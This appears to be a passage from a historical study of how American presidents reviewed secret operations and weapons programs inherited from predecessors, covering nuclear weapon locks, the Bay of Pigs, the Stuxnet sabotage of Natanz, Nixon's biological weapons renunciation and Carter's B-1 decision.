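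In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The weapons could stay near the front line, ready for war, while the codes were kept elsewhere. This let a president keep control without bringing the bombs home or trusting every guard and pilot to obey. The military accepted the locks slowly because commanders feared a code might not arrive when they needed it. Strategic bombers and land-based missiles received comparable controls later, but for decades the Navy's missile submarines relied mainly on procedures that required several officers to act together.

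How much control the lock gives back to a president depends on who holds the code. If a regional commander with predelegated authority also has it, the lock restrains only the pilots and guards below that commander. If only the president's staff can release the code, the lock can prevent any unauthorized use, but forces may be unable to respond if an attack destroys Washington. Kennedy and Johnson kept both the locks and the predelegation, so the president had more physical control in peacetime than in the emergency for which Eisenhower had written his orders.

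### Proceed, defer or consult

An outgoing president with a major decision pending can make it, leave it to the successor, or ask the successor what to do.

An outgoing president has the legal authority to proceed until the last day of the term. Foreign rivals keep working during an American election, and an operation that took years to prepare may have only a short period in which it can succeed. The case for proceeding is especially strong for orders that protect the country during the change of power. If Eisenhower had canceled the emergency instructions in December 1960, it would not have helped Kennedy, who would have had to write new ones during his first week. The case is weaker for an experiment like Mike, which served no immediate military purpose.

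Deferral makes most sense when the act is irreversible, waiting does little harm and the successor might reasonably decide otherwise. Postponing a test from November to April leaves the new president free to hold it or cancel it. On this reasoning, even a small chance that Eisenhower would have chosen a test ban could justify a few months' delay, because so much depended on the outcome. The case for waiting is weaker if delay exposes troops to attack or allows an enemy to discover the operation. A president may also defer to avoid blame, leaving the successor a problem that has become harder in the meantime.

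An outgoing president can keep to the timetable and still consult the successor who will live with the result. If Truman had accepted Bethe's preferred date of 15 November, Snapp could have gone to Augusta on 11 November to ask Eisenhower about the test instead of reporting it to him. Eisenhower might well have told him to go ahead, and the test would then have taken place only about two weeks late. A similar approach has worked on less secret matters. In January 2009, George W. Bush, who still held the legal power to do so, asked Congress for the second half of a $700 billion bank rescue fund at the request of Barack Obama, who would spend the money.

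But a president-elect may not want to share responsibility without authority. Franklin Roosevelt refused Herbert Hoover's appeals for joint action on the banking crisis in the winter of 1932–33 for roughly that reason. Secrecy makes a shared decision about a weapon harder, because the president-elect may have no cleared adviser and only a few days to think. Eisenhower could not keep Dean's report overnight. Asking him about Mike on 11 November would have been fairer than telling him afterward. But to give a useful answer, he would have needed someone to explain the panel's case for waiting, and the commission that sent Snapp wanted the test to succeed.

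## Taking over a secret operation already under way: Cuba in 1961 and Iran in 2009

Along with Eisenhower's war plans, Kennedy inherited a small army of Cuban exiles, whom the CIA was training in Guatemala to overthrow Fidel Castro. They landed at the Bay of Pigs 87 days after the inauguration, and Castro's forces defeated them in less than three days. In 2009 Barack Obama took over a campaign to wreck the machines that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Each president had heard about the operation he would inherit before taking office, and his predecessor had advised him to continue it.

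Two inquiries provide most of the evidence on Cuba. In *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, Kirkpatrick (1961) drew on interviews with about 125 CIA employees and judged only the agency's own conduct. General Maxwell Taylor, a retired Army chief of staff, led the other inquiry for Kennedy, and his Cuba Study Group (1961) reported in June. Its other members were Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general; Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations; and CIA director Allen Dulles. Dulles was therefore helping to judge his own operation, and according to a CIA history published by the National Security Archive, he was also the only witness at the group's last recorded meeting.

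### From guerrilla teams to an invasion force

On 17 March 1960 Eisenhower approved a CIA paper setting out a plan to organize an exile political movement, broadcast propaganda, build a network of agents inside Cuba and train a small force outside it. The CIA expected to spend six to eight months preparing members of the force, who would then slip into Cuba to lead local resistance groups. Kirkpatrick found that the government issued no other policy paper during the operation.

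The plan soon ran into trouble. The first airdrop, in late September, ended with the capture and execution of an agent. For most of the autumn the project had only one boat. Meanwhile the Soviet bloc sent Castro at least 30,000 tons of arms, and his police got better at catching infiltrators. The CIA officers in charge began to think about landing troops instead.

On 4 November, four days before the election, CIA headquarters cabled new instructions to Guatemala. According to the study group's narrative, the cable kept 60 men as guerrillas and switched the rest to training for a landing by sea and air. By then the committee overseeing covert action considered the original plan obsolete, according to Kirkpatrick, but it had not agreed on a replacement.

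| | Plan of March 1960 | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Small teams join and lead local resistance | One landing, meant to set off an uprising |
| Exile fighters | 200 to 300 | 1,511 |
| Staff of the CIA branch in charge | 40 | 588 |
| Cost | $4.4 million | More than $46 million |

Dulles described the new plan to Eisenhower on 29 November, and Eisenhower told the CIA orally to go ahead as quickly as possible. Because the landing was due after 20 January, Kirkpatrick read his instruction as permission to keep preparing until the next administration decided. The covert action committee heard the plan on 8 December, but Taylor's group found no evidence that the committee formally approved it.

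During the transition, officials postponed difficult decisions but let the preparations continue. On 13 January they refused a propaganda drop over Cuba because the administration was about to change. The CIA had also asked for decisions on American pilots, air strikes and two bases, one foreign and one domestic, but received approval only for the base in Nicaragua. Meanwhile, the force that Kennedy might have to disband kept growing, from 644 men on 28 January, the day of his first formal briefing as president, to 1,390 by 6 April.

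### Kennedy's reviews

Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, told Kennedy about it in Florida on 18 November, two weeks after the new training orders. On 19 January Eisenhower recommended continuing and accelerating the effort. He added that the United States could not allow Castro's government to survive, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

Kennedy discussed the plan at about ten meetings between late January and mid-April, in the same weeks that his staff were finding out about predelegation. As early as 27 January, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Robert McNamara that the plan "does not assure the accomplishment of the objective" and that nobody had planned in detail for what would follow. They proposed that several departments draw up an overall plan, with different degrees of American involvement for Kennedy to choose from. Taylor's group found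 that this proposal reached McNamara and then apparently got lost in the change of administration.

On 3 February the Joint Chiefs gave the landing "a fair chance of ultimate success", but said success would depend on a sizable uprising or on more troops. They admitted that they were judging the exiles from second- and third-hand reports, and asked to send officers to see for themselves. Two weeks later, Bissell quoted their phrase in a briefing paper for Kennedy but left out the admission. In the paper's conclusion, he raised the estimate to "a good chance of overthrowing Castro", or at the very least of causing a damaging civil war.

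Three officers visited the base in Guatemala in late February. They put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15 because the preparations were so visible, and in their air evaluation they judged that the attack would fail without it. If they were right on both points, the plan had at best a 15 percent chance of success. The air evaluation also included a warning that a single Cuban plane with machine guns could sink most of the invasion force. The Joint Chiefs approved the officers' report on 10 March but still told McNamara to expect initial success.

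### How Kennedy changed the plan

Kennedy worried most about how visible the American role would be. The CIA wanted to land near Trinidad, a town on the south coast close to the Escambray Mountains. On 11 March Kennedy said he was willing to risk going ahead, but not with a plan that involved the United States so openly. The CIA had a new plan ready four days later.

The new site was the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of Trinidad. It had an airfield, so the exiles' bombers could appear to be flying from inside Cuba, but it was surrounded by swamp. Kennedy wanted the ships to finish unloading before dawn and leave, so that the landing would look like a guerrilla uprising. The Joint Chiefs called the new plan feasible but preferred Trinidad. Kennedy approved it on 16 March and kept the right to cancel up to 24 hours before the landing.

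Moving the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs also removed the fallback. At Trinidad, defeated men could in theory have escaped into the mountains and fought on as guerrillas, which had made the plan more acceptable to Kennedy in February. On 29 March he asked whether they could still do this at the Bay of Pigs, and Bissell replied that the force would have to withdraw. But according to Burke's record of a lunch with Kennedy on 16 May, the president told Taylor's group that he had understood the men could become guerrillas, and that this had greatly influenced him. Either one of the records is wrong, or Kennedy heard something more encouraging after 29 March.

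Guerrilla warfare was hardly an option for the brigade. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) acknowledges that the brigade never trained as a guerrilla force after the agency organized it, although its officers and earliest recruits had learned guerrilla tactics. CIA staff discussed a retreat from the Bay of Pigs mainly with three senior Cuban officers, who showed little interest in planning for defeat.

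Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a White House meeting on 4 April, but Kennedy's other advisers there supported it. On 13 April Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine who headed the project's military staff, sent a telegram that described the exiles' leaders as very confident and added, "I share their confidence." The State Department's historians think the telegram largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

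### The landing

Eight exile bombers attacked three Cuban airfields on 15 April, and the CIA estimated that they had destroyed half of Castro's air force. The next evening Kennedy canceled a second round of strikes, due at dawn on the day of the landing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had advised this, partly because the United Nations was debating Cuba. Rusk then offered to let Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the deputy director of the CIA, telephone the president. Both declined, although Hawkins and the project's chief had just warned Bissell that canceling the strikes would lead to disaster.

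The exiles began landing early on 17 April. That morning Castro's remaining planes knocked out two supply ships, one of which carried a ten-day reserve of ammunition, and the other ships fled to sea. The men ashore had almost run out of ammunition by the second evening, and their resistance collapsed on 19 April. More than 100 of them died, and Castro's forces captured about 1,200. Four American airmen working for the CIA also died. According to the CIA, Kennedy accepted the resignations of Dulles and Bissell before either inquiry had reported.

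People still argue about whether the canceled air strikes caused the defeat. Taylor's group was inclined to think the beachhead could not have lasted long, even with enough ammunition, unless many Cubans or American forces had helped. Burke and Dulles dissented in a footnote, arguing that control of the air might have set off a "chain reaction of success throughout Cuba". Kirkpatrick thought the invasion might have been doomed from the start, since about 1,500 men faced an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. He added that Castro had arrested tens of thousands of suspects right after the first air raid, which left few people free to start an uprising.

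Bissell's rebuttal, *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell, January 18*, separated the government's decisions from the agency's. He had a point, because Kennedy's restrictions weakened an already weak plan. But the argument that the original plan would have worked came mostly from men who had backed it.

### Why the reviews did not stop it

Kennedy had many meetings about the landing but got little advice from anyone without a stake in it. Bissell wrote the main briefing paper and argued at the White House for the operation he was directing. Dulles took his military advice from officers working on the project. Hawkins helped to prepare the exiles and then vouched for them. The Joint Chiefs, who looked independent, later said they had regarded the landing as the CIA's operation and had received the final plan only orally, so their staff could not study it properly.

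Secrecy also shut out people who might have objected. The CIA's project review committee never considered the plan, and the agency's senior technical staffs had little say. The officers who ran agents in Cuba could not see the plan or enter the project's war room, though they were among the people best placed to know whether a resistance movement was waiting there. The CIA's chief of operations heard at least two warnings that the project was badly run and chose to stay out of it.

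Without outside checks, the planners could overstate their figures. On 11 March they counted about 1,200 guerrillas in Cuba and another 1,000 people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. A month later they reported "nearly 7,000 insurgents". Kirkpatrick concluded that this number must include people who merely opposed Castro.

The consequences of canceling were much easier to picture than those of failing. In his February paper, Bissell gave a whole section to the "dissolution" of the force, which he said would be the only alternative to using it within four to six weeks. He warned that angry exiles would talk to the press, friendly governments would lose face, and "David will again have defeated Goliath." But he expected a failed landing to leave a guerrilla force in the mountains, which he said would not be "a serious defeat".

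Kennedy later told Taylor's group that the need to use the brigade quickly or disband it had strongly influenced his decision. He thought it better to let the men fight in Cuba than to bring them back and have them complain that the United States had abandoned them. Kirkpatrick agreed that cancellation would have been embarrassing, but pointed out that the defeat was more embarrassing and that people died in it.

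By 5 April the project's leaders had a plan for calling off the invasion. They would take the men to sea, tell them that new intelligence had made the landing unwise, and send them to Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, to disband. If Kennedy had asked for such a plan in February, he could have weighed it against the landing while the force was half the size.

After March 1960, no one formally reconsidered whether the United States needed a paramilitary operation to remove Castro. Taylor's Cuba Study Group thought the Eisenhower administration should have canceled the project before Kennedy took office or turned it into a military operation under the Defense Department. But even after the defeat, the group reported a general feeling that there could be "no long-term living with Castro as a neighbor". The advisers Kennedy consulted disagreed much more about how to remove Castro than about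 whether to do it.

### Olympic Games, from Bush to Obama

The public record of the sabotage at Natanz, code-named Olympic Games, is much thinner. The main account, Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), is based on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) summarizes a similar Washington Post report that also cited officials. When these articles appeared, the American government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

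Iran's Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin faster than the speed of sound. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, after further enrichment, a bomb. In 2006, George W. Bush had few good options for stopping Iran's program. His administration had repeatedly considered air strikes but concluded they would inflame the region with uncertain results. The CIA had slipped faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. General James Cartwright of Strategic Command, which is responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, joined intelligence officials in proposing an attack on the computers that controlled the centrifuges. Bush was skeptical but approved it.

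The plant's computers were not connected to the internet, so spies and unsuspecting workers had to carry the code inside, at first on thumb drives. An early program mapped the control system and sent the results to the NSA. American and Israeli programmers then wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It made the centrifuges speed up or slow down so abruptly that they broke, while the control room received signals showing that everything was normal. The Americans tested it on centrifuges of the same type that Libya had given up in 2003. Near the end of Bush's term, officials laid the wreckage of one centrifuge on the table in the White House Situation Room.

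American officials wanted Israel involved partly for its knowledge of Natanz. They also hoped that Israeli leaders would be less likely to bomb the plant if they could see for themselves that the sabotage worked.

The first Olympic Games attacks on Iran, in 2008, were small. Days before the inauguration, Bush urged Obama to preserve two secret programs, Olympic Games and the drone strikes in Pakistan. Obama kept and expanded both. The Olympic Games planners brought him a giant foldout diagram of Iran's nuclear facilities, which they called the "horse blanket". He heard the results every few weeks, and certainly after a major attack, and authorized the next step, which was sometimes riskier than the last.

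Obama worried that any American admission of the sabotage would help other countries and hackers justify their own attacks. But he told aides that if it failed, sanctions and diplomacy would not have time to work and Israel might start a war.

In the summer of 2010, a new version of the worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz and from there to the internet. Security researchers found it and named it Stuxnet. CIA director Leon Panetta, Cartwright and Michael Morell, by then Panetta's deputy, had to tell the president that it had escaped. Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" They could not say how much Iran knew but offered evidence that the code was still causing havoc. He ordered the attacks to continue.

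### How much damage did it do?

Researchers could examine the Stuxnet code once it had escaped, so some claims about it rest on firmer ground than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bush advised Obama to keep the program, and Obama approved its main steps | Unnamed officials |
| The United States and Israel wrote the code | Unnamed officials; researchers who took the code apart did not identify its makers |
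| The code could damage centrifuges and hide what it was doing | Technical analysis |
| Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges | Technical analysis, which did not settle whether Stuxnet broke them |
| The sabotage delayed Iran by 18 months to two years | Internal government estimates, reported by Sanger; other experts doubted them |

In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* It describes a two-stage attack. The code first raised the centrifuges' frequency from 1,064 cycles per second toward 1,410 for fifteen minutes. About 27 days later, it slowed them toward 2 cycles per second for fifty minutes. This type of centrifuge often broke, but the institute found the losses higher than expected and called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. The institute was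 not certain, because parts of the attack were still unknown and the plant's control system might have limited the changes in speed.

The institute's dates do not match Sanger's. His sources told him that nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges went out of action a few weeks after researchers detected Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. The institute found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. An Iranian official said in November 2010 that the virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, which fits the institute's dates better. There may have been two losses, but if there was only one, it happened before the escape, and Obama's decision to carry on achieved less than the officials claimed.

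Either way, Iran recovered. By 2012 it had enough enriched uranium for five or more weapons, if it enriched the material further.

### Missile tests in North Korea

Obama in turn reportedly left a sabotage program to Donald Trump. In March 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests, hoping to ruin launches in their first seconds. Many of the missiles failed, including most of the Musudan missiles. But bad parts and poor workmanship could also have caused failures, and, unlike with Stuxnet, outside experts had no captured code to study. To judge whether the program was worth continuing, Trump would have needed to know how many of those launches would have failed anyway. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in July and November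 2017, so any delay was short.

### Questions for the first weeks

A new president can't master every detail of an inherited operation, but asking a few questions would reveal most of the problems that arose in Cuba. They are most useful in the first weeks, before the president has approved anything and has a reputation to defend.

| Question | Cuba, early 1961 | Iran, early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What did my predecessor approve, and how has it changed? | Guerrilla teams, in writing; an invasion, only by word of mouth | Sabotage of the centrifuges; the terms are still secret |
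| Who outside the program has checked its claims? | The Joint Chiefs, at first from second-hand reports | Nobody whom the public accounts identify, but the planners had broken real centrifuges in tests |
| What has to go right, and what happens if it doesn't? | Surprise, control of the air and an uprising; the fallback was mostly imaginary | The code has to get in and stay hidden; early failures would look like ordinary breakdowns |
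| What would it cost to stop now, and in two months? | Public embarrassment, increasing as the force grew | Little publicity, but a greater risk of an Israeli attack |
| Which decisions will come back to me? | One decision to launch, with no way to retrieve the men | Approval of further attacks, one step at a time |

In Kennedy's case, the answers would have been alarming. The plan had changed completely without a new written approval, nobody independent had seen the force, and success depended on several unlikely events happening together. The answers would have given him good reason to stop recruitment in February until he had decided, though they would not have forced him to cancel. The project's leaders briefly held off expanding the force to 1,000 men when they learned that Kennedy would take at least two more weeks to decide, but they later resumed.

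Asking the same questions would probably have led Obama to continue, at least at first, because he could watch the results of a small attack before approving a larger one. But it would also have shown him that his own officials did not fully control the weapon. The code had to spread to reach its target, so it could spread too far, and another country's programmers were working on it. When it escaped, one briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified it, and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity."

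### Were the operations simply too different to compare?

A skeptic could say that this gives the handover too much credit. Kennedy had to send some 1,500 men ashore on a fixed date, in an operation that newspapers had been reporting for months. Obama had code that he could use a little at a time and quietly withdraw. No exile army was waiting for him to decide, and nobody on the American side was likely to die if an attack failed. The operation in Iran might therefore have gone well, and the one in Cuba badly, however careful the president was.

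There is little evidence that Obama received more independent advice than Kennedy did. The people who told him in 2010 that the sabotage was still working were also running it, just as Bissell and Hawkins had been running the Cuba operation in 1961. Obama may have fared better mainly because his advisers' mistakes did less damage. The sources also make the contrast between the two cases look greater than it was, because the defeat in Cuba led to investigations with access to secret files, while accounts of the sabotage at Natanz come largely from people who took part and had reason to be proud of it.

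But the handover still mattered in Cuba, because some of what made the invasion so dangerous was not yet settled when Kennedy took office. More than half of the brigade joined after his inauguration, and the landing site, the timing and the air strikes all changed during his reviews. An adviser with no stake in the project could have told him in March that his changes had removed the escape route and made surprise and air cover even more important. Such advice probably could not have made the invasion succeed, but it might well have persuaded him to send the men to Vieques instead.

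## Reviewing inherited weapons: germ warfare in 1969 and stealth aircraft after 1977

Kennedy had 87 days to review the Bay of Pigs operation, which grew every week. Presidents usually have longer to review a weapons program, because no landing date forces a decision. Richard Nixon took 309 days to end American preparations for germ warfare, and Jimmy Carter took 161 days to cancel the B-1, a bomber the Air Force was ready to produce. But CIA officers kept some of the poison that Nixon had given up, and Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 four years after Carter canceled it.

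### The review that Laird wanted

The Army had worked on biological weapons since 1943, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s it had bombs and sprayers for spreading anthrax, tularemia and other diseases. Trials in the Pacific suggested that a single aircraft could infect people over a very large area.

The program had also become a political liability. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but critics attacked chemical and biological weapons together. In the summer of 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million requested for research on offensive weapons of both kinds, and in August senators added limits on open-air tests.

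Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, had spent sixteen years in Congress and knew what such votes meant. In April 1969 he recommended that the National Security Council review the programs at once, and Henry Kissinger, the national security advisor, took the proposal to Nixon. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the declassified papers, quotes a note in which Laird reminded an aide that he had requested the study himself. Because Laird headed the department that owned the weapons, the Pentagon could hardly treat the review as an outside attack.

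Nixon's order for the study, *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Office of the Historian), went to the secretaries of state and defense, the CIA director, the president's science adviser and the head of the arms control agency. It called for an account of the threat, the current programs and the possible alternatives. A working group from several departments, chaired by a State Department official, wrote the paper. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October.

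The council's staff then summarized the group's findings. After 25 years of research and production, the United States had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. Nixon had inherited laboratories, stocks and budgets with no stated purpose.

On 30 October senior officials discussed the draft for 90 minutes and sent it back. Minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019) show that they wanted its 11 issues sorted into three categories, a clearer line between offensive and defensive research, and the arguments for and against several disputed choices. The revised report ran to 51 pages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed a comparable study of Cuba in 1961, but Kennedy never received one.

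### What the military and the scientists argued

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons. They argued that an American stockpile would deter an enemy from using germs first, that it gave the president another option in a war, and that it cost little to maintain. They also said that if research stopped, an enemy might find something American scientists had missed.

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists with access to secret information, recommended ending the offensive program. Germs take days to make people ill, and sunlight, wind and immunity affect how many they infect, so a commander could not count on them in battle. If an enemy attacked with germs, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

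Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, also argued that the United States had nothing to gain from developing a cheap way to kill on a scale similar to nuclear weapons. It already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, and poorer countries might copy the cheap alternative.

The chiefs' best argument was deterrence, but it depended on a president preferring germs to the other weapons available for retaliation. Laird sided with the scientists on offensive weapons. The National Security Council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that the biological question was nearly settled.

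### What Nixon renounced

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. The formal text, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), treated chemical and biological weapons separately, as Laird had wanted:

| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Lethal and incapacitating germs | The United States would not use them |
| Biological research | Defensive purposes only |
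| Existing biological weapons | Laird to recommend how to dispose of them |
| Lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons | No first use, but kept for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Still permitted |

The military therefore lost weapons it had never used and kept the tear gas and herbicides it was using in Vietnam, which probably made the decision easier to accept.

The limit on research left room for interpretation because it did not rule out work on offensive aspects of germs that was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". Scientists testing a vaccine against anthrax need some anthrax, and they may need to know how an attacker would spread it. Whether their work was defensive depended on how much anthrax they made and what they meant to do with it, and outsiders could not easily check either.

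The November decision also did not mention toxins, poisons that living things produce. Toxins are not alive and cannot spread from person to person, and chemists can make some of them without the organism. Officials soon disagreed in the press over whether toxins counted as chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept, or biological weapons, which he had given up.

Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins on 14 February 1970. A memorandum of 20 February specified that the ban covered toxins however they were produced, whether by biological processes or "by chemical synthesis".

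Between 1970 and 1973 the Army destroyed its biological weapons, some of them in front of television cameras. Charles Senseney, who developed dart weapons at Fort Detrick, remembered cutting up the equipment with hacksaws and melting it down in ovens, and said the devices had been much easier to make than to get rid of. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon had ended the biological weapons program just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition.

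### The toxin in the storeroom

The Army also kept germs and poisons for the CIA. Under a 1952 agreement, a special division at Fort Detrick developed them for secret operations, along with devices for delivering them. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the project. One product was a tiny drill coated with shellfish toxin and hidden in a silver dollar. The U-2 pilot Gary Powers carried it over the Soviet Union in 1960 so that he could kill himself if captured.

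On 20 May 1975, CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a locked storeroom in Washington. Nixon had renounced toxin weapons more than five years earlier, and the United States had just ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans keeping such poisons except in small amounts for peaceful or protective purposes.

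A Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, questioned the people involved that September and published their testimony in *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, had received Nixon's order and agreed that it applied to the agency. He and Thomas Karamessines, who ran secret operations, decided to end the program. Karamessines gave the instructions to Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division, who later reported that he had carried them out.

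All of this was oral. Helms said that a secret organization would come to a halt if its members had to put everything in writing, and that he trusted both men completely. When Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, he replied that he had read it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else."

Nathan Gordon, who headed the chemistry branch under Gottlieb, swore that he never received an order to destroy anything. He learned of the policy from a newspaper editorial and then asked for the White House press release. He interpreted the policy as covering military weapons for use in war, and he and his colleagues regarded shellfish toxin as a chemical. In February 1970, they accepted Fort Detrick's offer to hand over the CIA's stock of 5 grams.

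Gordon's argument about chemicals was weak, because the February memorandum had closed that loophole. But the memorandum was classified secret, and Helms doubted that it had reached anyone below Karamessines, so Gordon had some reason to be confused about the policy, though he also had reason to ask. On 16 February he had dictated a draft memorandum for his superiors about what to do with the stock. Helms and Karamessines testified that they had never seen the draft.

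William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, gave a less forgiving account, in which the former branch chief said his superior had told him to have the CIA's materials at Fort Detrick destroyed. The branch chief passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which he had already moved to Washington. Sayre Stevens, who investigated the case for the CIA, thought the technical staff had been so impressed by how hard the toxin was to extract that "they simply could not bear to have it destroyed." Nobody asked to use it for research during the five years it was stored in Washington.

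No one ever fully explained the amount, either. Fort Detrick's records listed about 5 grams belonging to the CIA, less than half of what was found. The rest may already have been in the CIA's laboratory, which Gordon said he did not search in 1970.

The 1969 review had also missed the CIA's stock. Helms thought the agency would not normally have told the study group about such a secret activity, and he did not recall mentioning it to Kissinger or Nixon. He suggested Nixon might have known about it from his eight years as vice president, but said he did not know. The study was careful and gave Nixon real alternatives, but it could only assess the weapons its members knew about.

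The toxin came to light after Colby repeatedly told CIA employees to report questionable past activities and an officer who was not directly involved mentioned the Fort Detrick project. A search of the files found little because the people running the project had written little down. The search would have been much shorter if Nixon had sent someone from outside the agency to inspect its storerooms in 1970.

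### What the Soviet program proves

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Nixon had told the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological weapons, but the West did not learn the size of the Soviet effort until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

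Critics of Nixon's decision say that the United States gave up a bargaining chip for a treaty with no inspections, and that Moscow took advantage. Defenders reply that the Soviet program began long before 1969 and existed alongside the American one, so there is little reason to think keeping American germ weapons would have restrained it. The United States also kept its nuclear deterrent.

The defenders have the better argument about deterrence, but the critics are right that renouncing a weapon does not show whether the other side has done the same. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. They were wrong about the Army, but the discovery of the CIA's toxin must have encouraged their suspicion.

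### The bomber that Ford left undecided

The B-1 was meant to replace the aging B-52 by flying low and fast through Soviet air defenses. When Gerald Ford left office, his budget provided for 244 B-1s. A study in the Office of the Historian's *Executive Summary of a Paper Prepared in the Office of the Secretary* shows that Ford's Pentagon "strongly" supported starting production.

Carter could still stop the B-1 bomber. In 1976 opponents in Congress had pressed for spending restrictions so that the winner of the election could decide, and the Air Force signed an unusual contract that released money to Rockwell, the manufacturer, one month at a time. The contract limited what the government would owe if Carter canceled by 30 June 1977. After that date, the amount might have to be settled in court.

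Carter had called the B-1 wasteful during the campaign, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). But he did not cancel it at once. His secretary of defense, Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, was leaning toward the B-1 when he took office, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Brown proposed slowing the program, re-evaluating it and buying five aircraft instead of eight in the next budget.

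Carter also inherited a much more secret project, known as stealth, to make aircraft hard to detect by radar. Radar finds an aircraft by detecting radio waves that bounce off it. Engineers can greatly reduce that reflection by choosing the right shape for the aircraft and covering it with materials that absorb radio waves. Under Ford, a Pentagon research agency had paid for stealth studies, and in 1976 it chose Lockheed to build two small test aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* reports that officials told Carter about the stealth work after his election. The first test aircraft did not fly until December 1977, five months after the B-1 decision.

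### How much did stealth count?

The best evidence is the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, written to Carter that June. It drew on several months of work by Victor Utgoff, a member of Brzezinski's staff. Utgoff could examine the Pentagon's case without working for the Pentagon, so Carter had the kind of second opinion that Kennedy lacked in 1961.

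Brown had warned that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy more than twice as many remaining targets as the United States could. Brzezinski replied that both sides would have run out of worthwhile targets long before that, and asked whether it was worth spending vast sums to "make the rubble bounce".

Brzezinski mainly argued that Carter could wait before buying a new bomber. Every option the Pentagon preferred involved arming some B-52s with cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that could be launched from outside Soviet defenses. These missiles would keep the old bombers useful for longer. The Pentagon's own figures suggested that starting a year late and building faster would even cost less. Waiting might also avoid spending $25 billion on the B-1 if it turned out to be the wrong aircraft.

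He then listed what the government could learn more about during a delay: arms control talks, Soviet defenses, whether the B-1's electronic jamming worked, and how cruise missiles performed against good defenses. The last item was whether "a promising new Air Force concept for building essentially invisible aircraft or cruise missiles" would succeed. If it did, he wrote, the arguments for bombers that had to get past Soviet defenses might disappear. The memorandum came with a page and a half of analysis on stealth cruise missiles, which, according to the memorandum, Brown's paper did not include.

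In a second memorandum about a week later, Brzezinski told Carter that the Pentagon's study was honest but "somewhat biased", because it reused an earlier one that had made worst-case assumptions about cruise missiles. He also pointed out that stopping the B-1 program would only get harder. It employed about 35,000 people and had produced three aircraft. In two years it would employ more than 50,000 and have 15 to 20 aircraft.

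Brzezinski passed on a suggestion from the budget office for making it easier to win support for cancelling the B-1. The government could keep the bomber in research, put cruise missiles on B-52s and begin studying a new aircraft to carry more of the missiles. The study might include recent ideas for making an aircraft harder to detect by radar.

Carter canceled B-1 production on 30 June. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the B1 Bomber*, he called it one of the most difficult decisions he had made in office. In public, he justified it by citing the B-52 and the cruise missile. He could not mention stealth, so listeners could not know that a better bomber might be coming.

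Stealth probably made a modest difference to Carter's decision on the B-1. It gave him another reason to wait, but the case for waiting was strong without it, and no stealth aircraft had yet flown in June 1977. Brown always maintained that stealth was not a factor. He had an interest in saying so, since admitting otherwise would have confirmed how early the government had begun to count on stealth, but his own paper for Carter supports him. The written record may understate its influence, because people would often have discussed so secret a subject in person, and Time reported that Carter and Brown talked about the B-1 dozens of times. Still, the surviving evidence does not support the claim that Carter canceled the B-1 because he had a stealth bomber in reserve.

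### Canceling a bomber with 40,000 workers

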